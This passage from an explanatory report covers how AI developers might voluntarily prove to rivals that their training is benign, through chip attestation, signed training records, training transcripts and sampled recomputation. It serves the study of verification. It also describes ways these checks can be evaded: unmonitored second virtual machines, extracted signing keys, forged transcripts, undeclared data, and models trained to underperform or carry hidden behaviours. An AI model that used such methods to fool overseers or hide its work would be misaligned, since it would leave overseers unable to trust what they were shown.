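# Voluntary hardware attestation and workload verification as one-sided proof of benign AI training

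## What would a developer be trying to prove, and to whom?

AI verification means checking claims about how someone builds or uses artificial intelligence when the checker has no particular reason to trust those claims. Most writing on the subject concerns treaties, in which two states agree on a rule and each wants to know that the other is keeping it. But a developer, meaning a company or state body that trains AI models, could also show a rival evidence about its own training without a treaty and without asking for anything in return.

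During training, thousands of specialised chips process a large body of data for weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers (its weights) until it performs well. The developer wants to show that this work is benign, but the meaning of "benign" depends on the audience. A rival company might take it to mean that nobody is cutting corners on safety, while a rival state is more likely to take it to mean that nobody is building a weapon, or a system powerful enough to serve as one. Both are concerned with what the chips are doing and why, which outsiders cannot see.

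### What an outsider can learn from a data centre

The chips that train a customer-service assistant can also train a model that plans cyberattacks. Both jobs use the same arithmetic, mostly multiplying large tables of numbers, and much of the same software. Sometimes even the same finished model can serve both purposes. A model that finds flaws in programs so that engineers can repair them has also found flaws that somebody could exploit. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes computing power as far more "dual-use", meaning useful for both civilian and military ends, than the fissile material in a bomb.

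According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), satellite photographs and intelligence work can show the broad shape of a state's activity, such as how much it is investing in chips and electricity. These methods do not reliably give detailed knowledge of the computations themselves.

Scholars of international security studied this problem long before AI. They call it the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself can make its neighbours less safe. The dilemma eases when defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. Forts cannot be used to invade, so a state that builds little else is hard to mistake for an aggressor, and states content with what they have can recognise one another. Where the two kinds of weapon look alike, an observer has to guess at intentions. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish statesman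 at the disarmament talks between the world wars, joked that whether a weapon is offensive depends on which end of it you are looking at. The British foreign secretary, John Simon, gave a fair answer to such scepticism when he said that some weapons are clearly offensive or clearly defensive, even if no precise line separates the two kinds.

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) applied this reasoning to the line between military and civilian technology. They scored 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves on two qualities. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use. Integration is how widely the technology has spread through the armed forces and the economy. A rival needs closer inspection to detect cheating when distinguishability is low, but such inspection is riskier for the inspected state when integration is high,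 because inspectors also see things unrelated to the agreement. Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of low distinguishability and high integration a "dead zone", and found almost no arms control agreements there.

Nuclear technology stayed out of the dead zone because it is a niche technology. An enrichment plant that makes power-station fuel can also make bomb material, and a US official observed in 1967 that states could often find each other's nuclear facilities unaided but could rarely tell what went on inside them without inspection. The same could be said of data centres. Yet states accepted nuclear inspections, because a civilian reactor reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. West German officials did fear that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial know-how, but in the records that Vaynman and Volpe examined, they raised no security concerns beyond the nuclear programme.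 Anti-satellite weapons did fall into the dead zone. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, because spacecraft built for other missions could attack satellites, and that inspecting those spacecraft might reveal too much.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to land in the dead zone and call the obstacles to controlling it insurmountable. Harack and colleagues are more hopeful, at least about computing in data centres. They judge that rules on it can't be verified today but would be verifiable after about five years of serious effort. The disagreement depends on whether checking compliance must always reveal other secrets. A human inspector remembers whatever he sees, including things he didn't come to inspect, but a computer program that both sides have read line by line can, in principle, examine secret data, report one agreed result and keep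 nothing else. If engineers can build such a system to withstand a determined state, the trade-off that produced the dead zone becomes much milder. The historical record supports Vaynman and Volpe, and most of what Harack and colleagues have designed still needs to be built.

### Developer, rival and auditor

The literature usually calls the party that offers evidence the Prover and the party that examines it the Verifier. Under a treaty each state is both, and this mutual exposure gives states much of their reason to comply. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) points out that no outside authority can force states to honour an arms control agreement, so they rely on reciprocity, where a state that cheats can expect the others to cheat too.

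Unilateral disclosure has no such backing. The developer shows evidence, and the rival owes nothing in return, neither evidence of its own nor a promise to behave differently. The two have not agreed on a rule, so they have no shared definition of a violation. The developer chooses what to show. The rival cannot insist on a follow-up question or a second visit, and it will naturally wonder what the developer left out. (Harack and colleagues use "unilateral verification" for something quite different, namely watching another state without its cooperation.)

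A developer can also publish evidence about a training run without slowing down. That makes one-sided disclosure much easier to ask for than one-sided restraint, though it may still reveal some of the developer's secrets. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that states may refuse to limit their own AI work if they cannot trust others to do the same. Cankaya and colleagues quote the US vice president, JD Vance, making the same point about a pause that China might not join.

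A developer can show its evidence to an auditor, such as an accounting firm, a government safety institute or a specialist nonprofit. The auditor sees material that the developer would never hand to a competitor and passes on only a conclusion. This protects the developer's secrets, but the rival has to trust the auditor. An American auditor might satisfy another American company but not the Chinese government. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a short brief by independent scientists, describes checks in the hardware itself as most attractive where the parties cannot find a third party they all trust.

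### The ladder of claims

"Our training is benign" is too vague to check. It has to become a set of narrower statements, and these differ a good deal in difficulty. Suppose a developer has spent a summer training what it describes as a commercial coding assistant. It might say:

1. This cluster performed about 10²⁶ arithmetic operations between June and September.
2. It ran this training program on these datasets.
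3. The finished model scores below a stated level on tests of cyberattack skill.
4. We made the model to sell to software companies.
5. We trained no other large model during that time, here or anywhere else.

The amount of computing a developer uses is comparatively easy to verify. Brundage and colleagues observed that a chip can perform only a finite, known number of operations per second, so a count of chips and hours sets a ceiling on the total. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists the amount of computing, and its division between training models and running them, among the things outsiders could verify now or soon. But the total offers limited reassurance, because it gives only a rough idea of how powerful a model might be and doesn't show what kind of model it is. Better training methods also keep changing how much capability a given amount of computing produces.

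Code and data are also facts that a developer can record in detail. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) sets out what a signed record of a training run could include: identifiers and fingerprints of the datasets, the training scripts, the software environment, a summary of the settings, the type of chip, and the start and end times. Nothing on that list concerns purpose, and a dataset's fingerprint doesn't establish what the dataset contains. A file labelled "public code" might hold something else, so a person or a trusted program has to look inside. For this reason, Baker and colleagues separate two tasks: verifying that a model came from the declared process, and verifying that the declared model, data and code have the properties that matter.

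Claims about a model's capabilities involve some judgement. A test score is a fact, but "the model cannot do this" is an inference from the score, and a model might fail a test because the test was poor or because its developer trained it to underperform. Looking inside the model to see what it has learned would help, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board considers current techniques inadequate for proving anything reliable about a model's inner workings to another party.

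Deciding what a model is for means judging intent, which no instrument can measure. A coding assistant that can find security flaws may be sold as a product, but it could later be used for intelligence work with the same weights on the same chips. Baker and colleagues make a related point about treaties: even after inspectors confirm that a model used fewer than a set number of operations, someone still has to judge whether that limit addresses the danger people had in mind. The closest checkable substitute for purpose is use. Records of which jobs the chips ran, or who the model's customers were, can support an argument about intent but can't prove it, and they apply only to the period they cover.

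The claim that nothing else was trained is also factual, but it may be the hardest to establish because it is a negative and covers every chip the developer could reach. Baker and colleagues split the problem into accounting for all the work done in known data centres and ruling out hidden data centres or scattered collections of chips. Cankaya and colleagues designed a device to record all traffic in and out of a data centre, which addresses the known site but leaves hidden chips out of scope. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a proposal to seal an extra processor into a tamper-proof case with each AI chip to record the chip's work. Together, those records could support a negative claim about the chips in such cases, but they would not cover chips that were never put in one.

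A rival therefore cannot treat proof of one claim as partial proof of the others. A developer might prove the size of a training run, for example, when the rival is mainly worried about what is happening in a different building.

### The tools

Proposals for backing up these claims use four technical terms. Attestation is a signed statement from a chip about its own identity and the software loaded on it. Confidential computing means running software in a hardware-protected area that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. A commitment is a short cryptographic fingerprint of a record, which the developer publishes early. It doesn't reveal the record, but a version altered later will not match it. A workload log records which jobs ran on which chips, for how long and for what stated purpose. Instruments can record the chips and times, but the stated purpose comes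 only from the developer.

Some of this is ordinary commercial technology. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, notes that Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips support confidential computing. He also describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic inspected code together and then ran it on private data from more than one organisation. He thinks this is probably good enough for checking commercial models. He would not rely on it against a serious attempt by the United States or China to break it, because its designers did not have such an opponent in mind.

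### From verifiable claims to pacing

The idea of asking AI developers for checkable claims took shape in April 2020, when Brundage and 58 co-authors published a paper that grew out of a workshop the year before. It appeared a month before OpenAI's GPT-3. Their main complaint was that companies had adopted ethics principles that outsiders could not hold them to. They wanted "verifiable claims", statements precise enough for evidence to support or refute. Among other questions, they asked how a developer could verify that its competitors were following good practice instead of cutting corners. They urged industry to develop security features for AI chips, and at least one laboratory to measure the computing behind a single project in great detail. They discussed arms control in an appendix, which they labelled exploratory.

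By 2025, agreements between rival states had moved from an appendix to the main subject. Baker and colleagues and Harack and colleagues both wrote about them at length, and both assumed that the other side might cheat using a government's resources. Baker and colleagues expected that a determined state could get around the technical checks until research had made substantial progress. The experts behind the UN brief disagreed about whether useful hardware checks between states were two years and tens of millions of dollars away, or impossible.

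On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement about the prospect of AI systems automating AI research. It asked the US government to support international work on technical and institutional ways to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported 1,134 signatures at the launch and official endorsements from Anthropic and OpenAI; the count later reached 1,171. The signatories wanted the option to slow down but did not call for a slowdown. They said nobody had slowed down alone because every company and country is under intense competitive pressure "not to unilaterally slow". One signatory, John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like the laboratories to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily,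 before the government gets involved.

In November 2026, a group that included Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), on how the two countries might turn broad goals for AI into concrete claims that each could check. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the firm Amodo (2026) describes its own pilot, which repeats samples of declared work on a rack of Nvidia chips, and a test site run by the startup Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team attacks verification equipment and publishes the results, including failures. Amodo's examples of what such systems might establish are all about machines: that certain chips are only running finished models and not training new ones, that the model in use is the one that passed its tests, and that training is following the agreed code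 and data. Amodo asked companies and governments which claims they most need checked, because some verification tools can check only one.

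## What does a chip's attestation show about a training run?

Attestation is already a commercial product, but it was designed to protect customers' data from cloud companies. For example, a hospital that rents a server to run a model on patient records can first check that the server has a genuine chip in its protected mode, running software the hospital wrote, so that the cloud company's staff cannot read the records. A developer can use the same cryptography to show a rival the same evidence, but the rival learns much less from it than the hospital does, because the developer is the one under suspicion, wrote the software and may well own the machines.

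### How a chip signs for its software

Nvidia fuses a secret signing key into each of its recent data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI training) during manufacture. According to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, software, firmware and the host computer never have access to this key. The chip can sign messages with it, and Nvidia issues a certificate confirming that the key belongs to a chip it made. Anyone who trusts Nvidia's certificates can therefore check that a signed message came from a real Nvidia chip.

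The chip also needs something worth signing, so the machine keeps a record of its own start-up. Computers start in stages. A small program in permanent memory loads the firmware, the low-level software that operates the hardware. The firmware loads a bootloader, and the bootloader loads the core of the operating system. Before each stage hands over control, it computes a fingerprint of the next one. (Engineers call such a fingerprint a hash.) The hardware folds every new fingerprint into a running value *m*:

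*m*(new) = H( *m*(old) ‖ H(next stage) )

H is the function that computes fingerprints, and ‖ means "joined end to end". Since each value depends on the one before, a machine that loads altered firmware early ends up with a different *m*, even if the later stages are unaltered.

*Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) describes this sequence as a chain of trust. Nothing measures the first link, the root of trust, so everyone has to assume that it works. Designers keep it as small as they can and often store it in read-only memory, which protects it from tampering but makes flaws very hard to fix.

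The verifier starts the check by sending a nonce, a random number that it has not used before. The chip puts the nonce into a report with its measurements and signs the whole thing. Because the nonce is new, the developer cannot answer with a report saved from last month. A user's post on Nvidia's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, sets out what the verifier does next for a Hopper GPU:

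1. It checks the chip's certificate, including whether Nvidia has since withdrawn it.
2. It checks the signature on the report against that certificate.
3. It compares the measurements of the GPU's driver and start-up firmware with Nvidia's reference values.

Reference values are the fingerprints that genuine software should produce. Nvidia generates them whenever it builds a new driver or firmware version, according to its *Introduction* to the service. Nvidia's *Architecture Overview* describes a cloud service that compares a GPU's evidence with these values and returns a signed verdict. Outsiders can make the comparison without that service, but they have to get the reference values from Nvidia. A wiki page of the IETF, the internet standards body, shows how anyone can query them directly. Intel's attestation service can check the GPU's evidence without Nvidia's verdict but still relies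 on Nvidia for the reference values and the certificate status. This reliance is a drawback for a rival that distrusts Nvidia.

Attestation requires a private key in the chip, and anyone who extracts that key can forge reports. Ruiloba Portilla contrasts this with secure boot, in which a device refuses to run software that lacks the manufacturer's signature. Secure boot needs only a public key, which an attacker gains nothing by reading. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026), an explainer written during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), notes that anyone at the manufacturer who can certify new keys can also forge reports. It ranks the origin of the keys as the hardest part of the hardware to accept.

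### Where the training program comes in

If all the checks succeed, then according to Nvidia, the GPU is genuine and runs authentic Nvidia firmware. This is useful to know, but the GPU would pass the same checks whether it was running a bioweapons project or a spelling checker.

To learn anything about the program, the verifier needs a report from the server's main processor (CPU), which runs the operating system and the training program and sends batches of arithmetic to the GPUs. Recent Intel and AMD processors can run a whole virtual machine (a computer simulated in software, with its own operating system) inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), the protected area used for confidential computing. The hardware encrypts the TEE's memory. The processor measures what the virtual machine contained at launch and signs the result. Software inside the virtual machine collects reports from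 the GPUs and opens encrypted connections to them. Nvidia's service then checks the CPU and GPU evidence together. The owner of a secret, such as the key that decrypts a model, releases it into the virtual machine only after this check succeeds.

The launch measurement covers only what its designers included in it. Gloria Z thinks gaps in coverage are perhaps the most likely way for the whole scheme to fail. If the measurement omits a setting that affects the program's behavior, an operator can change that setting without changing the fingerprint. The security firm Trail of Bits found that such gaps were a major source of weaknesses when it audited WhatsApp's private AI service. Tinfoil, a company that sells confidential AI services, addresses the problem by including a configuration file in its launch measurement. The first program to run then enforces the file's requirements.

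### From one chip to a rack

A large training run needs thousands of chips that constantly exchange partial results, so protecting a single GPU is of little use. Until recently the technology offered little more than that, and in 2025 researchers building on it still listed the lack of multi-GPU support as one of its limits.

Newer hardware has removed that obstacle. Nvidia's Blackwell servers can protect up to eight GPUs together and encrypt the links between them. The next generation, Rubin, extends the protected area to a full rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, which Nvidia describes as a single security domain covering 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the connections among them. Nvidia (2026) announced on 31 May that production was ramping up and that shipments would start in the autumn, and it named eleven cloud providers that were adopting its confidential computing. The Next Web's *Nvidia says Vera Rubin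 is in full production* later reported deliveries to OpenAI, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Meta, among others. Buyers of the racks do not have to use the protected mode, let alone show the resulting reports to a competitor.

Even at 72 GPUs per rack, a run on 10,000 GPUs would fill about 139 racks, and a verifier would have to establish that they all belonged to one system. At a conference in June, two Nvidia engineers, Nertney and Gilson (2026), presented a solution for several linked machines and listed the remaining obstacles. Manufacturers implement attestation inconsistently, the standards for attestation policies have gaps, and it is hard to bind components together firmly enough that nobody can substitute one for another or pass off a report from somewhere else as local. These components include network cards as well as processors. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference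 Measurement Sharing* describes network cards that carry their own certificates, with fingerprints of their firmware.

Some developers would also need more than one manufacturer's system. The blogger elsiejang1 points out in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that Anthropic trains and runs its models on Amazon's and Google's chips as well as Nvidia's, and that OpenAI has arranged to add chips from AMD and Broadcom. Each type has its own security design, so a rival that wanted reports from the whole fleet would have to understand and trust several of them.

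On 21 October 2026 Nvidia launched Confidential Bare Metal, which lets frontier developers run sensitive work on dedicated servers in other companies' data centres, as Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) reported. Nvidia says AI laboratories operate and verify the environment themselves and keep the infrastructure provider outside the trusted boundary. This suits a laboratory that fears theft very well, but not a rival that fears the laboratory, because the laboratory is inside the boundary and does the checking.

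### What the protection costs

Nvidia advertises up to 98% of normal performance with confidential computing switched on. In its own tests, it ran Qwen 3.5, an open model with 397 billion parameters, on Blackwell Ultra GPUs with the protection on and off, under fourteen combinations of load and prompt length. The protection reduced output by between 1.0% and 7.5%, and by just under 4% on average, and only two of the fourteen tests reached the advertised 98%.

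Most of the performance loss comes from encrypting the traffic between CPU and GPU. Each batch of work the CPU sends has a fixed extra delay, so splitting work into many small batches adds more delay than sending a few large ones. The attestation check adds almost none, because it normally happens once, at start-up, and doesn't affect later requests.

These figures are for inference, or running a finished model. Training makes the chips exchange far more data with one another, so how well the figures carry over depends on how much encrypting that exchange slows training. If the average loss were the same, a developer with 1,000 GPUs would lose the equivalent of about 40. A company protecting its own secrets may consider that loss worthwhile, but one that turned on the protection only to reassure a rival would get nothing in return.

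### From a started machine to a trained model

The rival cares about the finished model, but a start-up report describes only the beginning of the run. Guo, Paverd and colleagues explain in *VerifiableFL* (2024, revised 2026) why such a report reveals little about the model. The launch measurement covers the training code and the software around it, but usually not the data, which may not have arrived yet. If someone skips a step halfway through the run, such as removing personal information from the data, the report stays the same. To connect the report to the finished model, an auditor would have to repeat the training and check whether it produced the same model.

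The proposed alternative is to have the hardware sign records throughout the run. Each record binds three fingerprints: the data that went into a step, the code that processed it, and the result. The result of one step is an input to another, so the records form a graph leading from the original datasets to the finished model. An auditor can follow the graph to check for gaps left by skipped steps, and to confirm that the required steps ran in the right order with the approved code.

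Guo and colleagues built their system for federated learning, in which several organisations train one model together without pooling their data. Banks might do this to detect fraud. Each bank trains the model on its own records and sends only the changes to a central party, which combines them and sends back a new version. This repeats for many rounds. Nobody can see whether the others are following the rules, so each participant is in much the same position as a rival trying to check a developer's training run.

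Guo and colleagues also propose an "exclave", which guarantees only that the right code ran and that nobody altered it. An ordinary TEE has to keep its contents secret as well, partly because the keys that sign its reports may sit in protected memory. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to make such memory leak, and a leaked key allows forgery. An exclave keeps its signing keys in hardware that no software can reach, so the operator can read everything else without being able to forge a record.

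Exclaves suit one-sided disclosure rather well. A developer already knows its own data and code, so hiding them from the machine's operator does not help the rival. The rival needs assurance that the records are true, which exclaves still provide. Exclaves are not yet available as designed, because they require small firmware changes that only the chip makers can make. Guo and colleagues tested a slightly less secure version on existing AMD processors and found that it slowed training by less than 12%. They measured federated jobs, so the figure may not hold for one developer's cluster, where thousands of chips exchange results at every step.

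Ruiloba Portilla describes the general goal as a workload certificate, a signed statement that particular code and data produced a particular model. The accompanying list of obstacles includes unsolved technical problems, the poor record of hardware security under attack, and the temptation to choose speed over protection. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* places cryptographic proof of training among the least mature of the 20 mechanisms it reviews, along with on-chip meters that would count operations. Nvidia's H100 has operation counters, but they are designed for debugging and are not tamper-resistant.

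### Testing the finished model inside a protected area

Attestation can also support a claim about what a finished model does. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for an auditor to test a model without receiving a copy of it or giving the developer the test questions. A developer could use a similar method to show that a model scores below a stated level on a test of cyberattack skill whose questions the developer had no chance to train it on.

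The protected area starts from a published software image and creates a fresh pair of keys. It includes the public key in its attestation, so the developer and the auditor can confirm that only this protected area can decrypt what they send. The developer then sends the encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted test code and questions. The tests run in a walled-off compartment, where neither the model nor the test code can tamper with the measurements, and produce a single overall score. The hardware signs a statement that binds the score to the fingerprints of the model, the test code and the questions, and the statement goes into a public log. People who later use the model can get a signed confirmation with each answer that the tested model produced it.

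Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which could not use GPUs at the time. They used a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and compressed its numbers to 4 bits each so that it would fit. They ran 500 prompts from each of three standard tests, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic requests. The prototype worked but was very slow, producing 1.84 tokens (word fragments) per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU.

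Producing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the protected area, $2.61 on comparable CPUs without protection and $0.12 on the GPU, so the protected version was nearly 50 times as expensive as the GPU. The paper's summary puts the costs at 2.2 times those of CPUs and 21.7 times those of GPUs, but the second figure compares unprotected CPUs with the GPU, so the two must be multiplied to get the full difference. Most of that difference came from using CPUs instead of a GPU, and Schnabl and colleagues expected a version on protected GPUs to reduce the overhead to about five times. Nvidia's later figures suggest it could be lower still.

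The compression may matter more than the price. The compressed model answered 51.4% of the general-knowledge questions correctly, and the uncompressed one 58.9%, although compression was not the only difference between the two set-ups. If an auditor is looking for dangerous skills, testing a weakened copy could make the original look safer than it is. The design includes a signed statement that the copy derives from the original, but this doesn't show how much the two differ in ability. Newer hardware can hold much larger models, which makes compression less necessary.

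Schnabl and colleagues also suggest running the same audit on hardware from several manufacturers, so that each party can rely on the one it trusts. This makes the score more credible but increases the risk of leaking the model, because a flaw in any one of the systems is enough to expose it.

### Attested services that outsiders can check

Apple already gives strangers this kind of evidence on a large scale. Its Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, handles AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. In June 2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that the service would also run in Google's data centres, on Nvidia GPUs and Intel processors. Apple wants to convince customers that nobody, including Apple and Google, can read their requests. An Apple device will send data only to servers whose software Apple has cryptographically approved, and Apple promises to publish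 all of that software for inspection. Security researchers can examine live machines in a research mode. Google Cloud says the underlying host software is open source.

Apple supplements the chips' protected mode with other safeguards. It keeps a ledger of all the Google hardware in the service, and it can add entries but cannot change past ones unnoticed. For components that could leak user data if compromised, it requires evidence from at least two independent manufacturers. Apple was still phasing in the full set of protections over the summer.

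Private Cloud Compute covers the use of finished models and offers no evidence about how Apple and Google trained them. Still, Gloria Z sees such services as a possible foundation for verification between states, because an auditor could request the same evidence from a server as a customer's phone does. The companies would maintain most of the system for commercial reasons, and governments would add a checklist.

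Publishing the software would be harder for a frontier AI developer than it is for Apple. Apple sells a promise of privacy, which would be undermined if nobody could inspect its server programs. A frontier developer's training code is one of its most valuable secrets, and rivals are the people it would least want to see it.

### A valid report for 1,000 chips

Suppose a developer trains a coding model on 1,000 Blackwell GPUs, in 125 servers of eight, and gives a rival valid start-up reports from every server. Suppose also that nobody has broken the hardware or copied its keys, and that the developer supplies signed records of each training step, in the style of VerifiableFL, although current products don't allow this.

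| What the rival wants to know | Start-up reports alone | With signed training records |
|---|---|---|
| Are these 1,000 genuine chips with known firmware? | Yes | Yes |
| Which program did the machines load? | Its fingerprint | Its fingerprint |
| Which data went in, and which model came out? | No | Their fingerprints |
| Does the program do only what the developer describes? | No | No |
| Did the machines do any other work? | No | No |
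| Is the model harmless, and what is it for? | No | No |

A program's fingerprint lets the rival confirm that the same program ran on all 125 servers and that nobody replaced it, but it doesn't show what the program does. To learn that, somebody has to read the source code and confirm that it produces a program with the reported fingerprint. The cleanest way to confirm this is a reproducible build, in which anyone who builds from the same source gets a bit-for-bit identical program. Gloria Z notes that few projects achieve this today. Many rely on a trusted build service instead, so the rival has to trust one more organisation.

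Reading the code might not tell the rival much anyway, because the same training program can serve either purpose depending on its data and rewards, and the rival has only fingerprints of the datasets.

A subtler problem is that an attestation from a virtual machine doesn't cover other work on the same server. Gloria Z points out that the operator could start a second virtual machine, with another model and no monitoring, and the first could not detect it. Every report the rival received would still be valid. In Gloria Z's example of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second, diverting 1% of capacity would yield 10²⁴ operations in roughly 100 days. That is the strict limit in a treaty that MIRI has proposed. With 1,000 GPUs, diverting 1% would take more than three years to reach the same total, and the developer would have to divert about a tenth of its capacity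 to reach it in four months. Diverting a small share of capacity is therefore much more serious in a large cluster, which is the kind rivals worry about. A start-up report also provides no information about chips that never produced a report.

The evidence also doesn't cover what happens to the model after the run ends. A signed record can show that a model with a certain fingerprint existed at the end of September, but in October the developer could copy that model to unattested machines and train it further for another purpose. The altered model would have a new fingerprint, which the rival would never see.

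## How can a declared training run be checked without handing it over?

Attestation depends on keys inside a chip, so it does little to reassure a rival that distrusts the chip maker. An older way to check a calculation is to repeat it. A developer with good records of a training run could let a verifier redo parts of it and check whether the results match the declared ones. Redoing the whole run would take as much computation as the original, and handing over the records would reveal the code, the data and the model. Most research is therefore about how little a verifier needs to repeat, and how to repeat it without exposing them.

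### Training transcripts

The idea began as a way to settle ownership disputes. In 2021 Jia and colleagues proposed "proof of learning", in which someone who claims to have trained a model presents intermediate copies of it from the training run. Developers routinely save these copies, called checkpoints, and a thief who stole only the finished model would not have them. A judge picks a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training from the earlier one in each pair and compares the result with the later one.

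*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) adapts this into a plan for checking large training runs. At random moments, each chip would store a fingerprint of whatever part of the model was in its memory. For every run, the developer would keep a training transcript of the settings, the data in the order it was used, and the checkpoints. An inspector who found a fingerprint on a chip would ask for the transcript of the run that produced it, then rerun sampled segments of the training to check whether the transcript was genuine.

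Shavit thought it plausible, but did not prove, that nobody could invent an innocent transcript to match a fingerprint from a forbidden run. A dishonest developer is harder to catch than someone who has stolen a model, because it has the true transcript to work from and may be willing to spend more on a false one than the original run cost. Researchers had already defeated the original proof-of-learning test. The developer does have to commit to a transcript without knowing which tests will follow, which helps the inspector. The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps some of its detection methods secret for the same reason.

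Shavit also suggested that responsible companies publish fingerprints of their transcripts before any rule requires it. This would show that the method works and might start an industry standard. It would not prove that those companies had trained nothing else.

Later that year, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, tested ways to catch false transcripts. They worked mainly with GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters (weights), and saved a checkpoint after every 1,000 of its 18,000 training steps. They noticed that a model predicts text unusually well just after training on it. For a text *d* and a checkpoint *W*, they measured this as

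*M*(*d*, *W*) = average loss on unseen text − loss on *d*

where loss is a score for how badly the model predicts a text. If the developer really used the declared text between two checkpoints, *M* should jump at the second one. Sampling 1% of the text was enough to expose checkpoints that did not come from training.

They also proposed using the dataset's fingerprint to determine the order of the training data. Changing one bit of the data would then reshuffle all of it, which makes it much harder to work backwards from a finished model to an innocent dataset. Together, the new tests take about 1.3% as much computing as the original training.

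These tests can miss undeclared data, because a verifier cannot look for traces of text it does not know about. When Choi and colleagues added undeclared computer code amounting to 5% of one segment, the memorisation test did not detect it. But the model's weights had changed by a suspicious amount during that segment, and repeating the segment gave a clearly different result. A modest addition confined to a few segments could still go undetected, as could the small amount of data needed to plant a hidden behaviour in a model.

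The method also does not cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task. Those attempts are the training data, and they do not exist until the run produces them, so the developer cannot commit to them beforehand. This matters more now than in 2023 because reinforcement learning has become a much larger part of building frontier models. The verifier in these experiments also had full access, including to the data and the weights, which no developer would give a rival.

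### Repeating a random sample

Later designs keep the transcript and change who sees it. They differ in detail, but recomputation generally goes like this:

1. The developer divides the run into pieces and publishes a commitment to the record of each one.
2. The verifier picks some pieces at random.
3. The developer loads the records of those pieces into computers in a sealed facility that both sides accept, and the computers check them against the commitments.
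4. The computers repeat the work and compare their results with the declared ones.
5. Only the verdict leaves the facility.

Who would build such a facility is a hard problem in its own right. The sampling is simple. If a fraction *f* of the records is false and the verifier checks *k* of them, the chance of catching at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

If 1% of the declared run is false (*f* = 1%), 300 checks (*k* = 300) have about a 95% chance of detecting it. If only 0.1% is false, the verifier needs about 3,000 checks for the same chance. This chance doesn't depend on the size of the run, so 300 checks work as well for a huge run as for a modest one if the same fraction is false.

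But the same fraction of a larger run takes more computing. If a developer declares a run of 10²⁶ operations and divides it into a million pieces, each piece would take one Nvidia H100 a little over a day at its full theoretical speed.

| False share of the records | Operations those records cover | Checks for a 95% chance | Time to repeat them on 100 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10²⁴ | 300 | 3 to 4 days |
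| 0.1% | 10²³ | 3,000 | 5 weeks |
| 0.01% | 10²² | 30,000 | About a year |

Real jobs run below theoretical speed, so the actual times would be longer, but a facility with 100 chips could still rule out large-scale lying about a frontier run fairly quickly. It would struggle to rule out a lie about 10²² operations, which might be enough to give a finished model a new skill.

Repeating a small piece of a training run takes little compute, but storing many pieces takes a lot of space, because each needs a copy of the model to start from. In their June 2026 proposal, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang estimate that one copy of a model with 405 billion parameters takes about 810 gigabytes, so a million copies would take 810 petabytes. They suggest keeping only the copies from the last 100 steps, which fit in 81 terabytes, or saving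 copies less often and repeating the work from the nearest earlier one.

The formula holds only if the developer committed to the records before the verifier chose which pieces to check. Otherwise the developer could correct the chosen pieces and leave the rest false. The choice must also be random and outside the developer's control, which is a problem when the disclosure is one-sided, because the rival may decline to take part. An auditor could choose instead, if the rival trusts the auditor. Sampling can test only records that exist, so it cannot detect work the developer never recorded.

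A verifier may not need a 95% chance of detection. Shavit assumes a "covert adversary", a party that would like to cheat but only if it can avoid getting caught. Such a party weighs the gain from cheating against the chance and consequences of getting caught. A developer that volunteered its records risks only its credibility, not an agreement, so the same chance of detection deters it less.

### Why honest repeats differ

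The formula also assumes that the verifier will recognise a false record when it reruns the recorded computation. This can be difficult because two honest runs of the same job can give slightly different numbers.

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different answer, even when every step follows the rules. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right first gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000. Adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

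A GPU adds thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the chip type, the software version, how the developer has split the model across chips, and how many examples the chip processes together (the batch size). In some programs the order also depends on which part of the chip finishes first, so the same chip can produce different results from the same inputs. Each training step starts from the result of the last, so small differences grow.

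One solution is to accept small differences. Choi and colleagues repeat the training from checkpoint *W*ᵢ₋₁, get their own version *Ŵ*ᵢ of the next checkpoint, and compare it with the declared one, *W*ᵢ:

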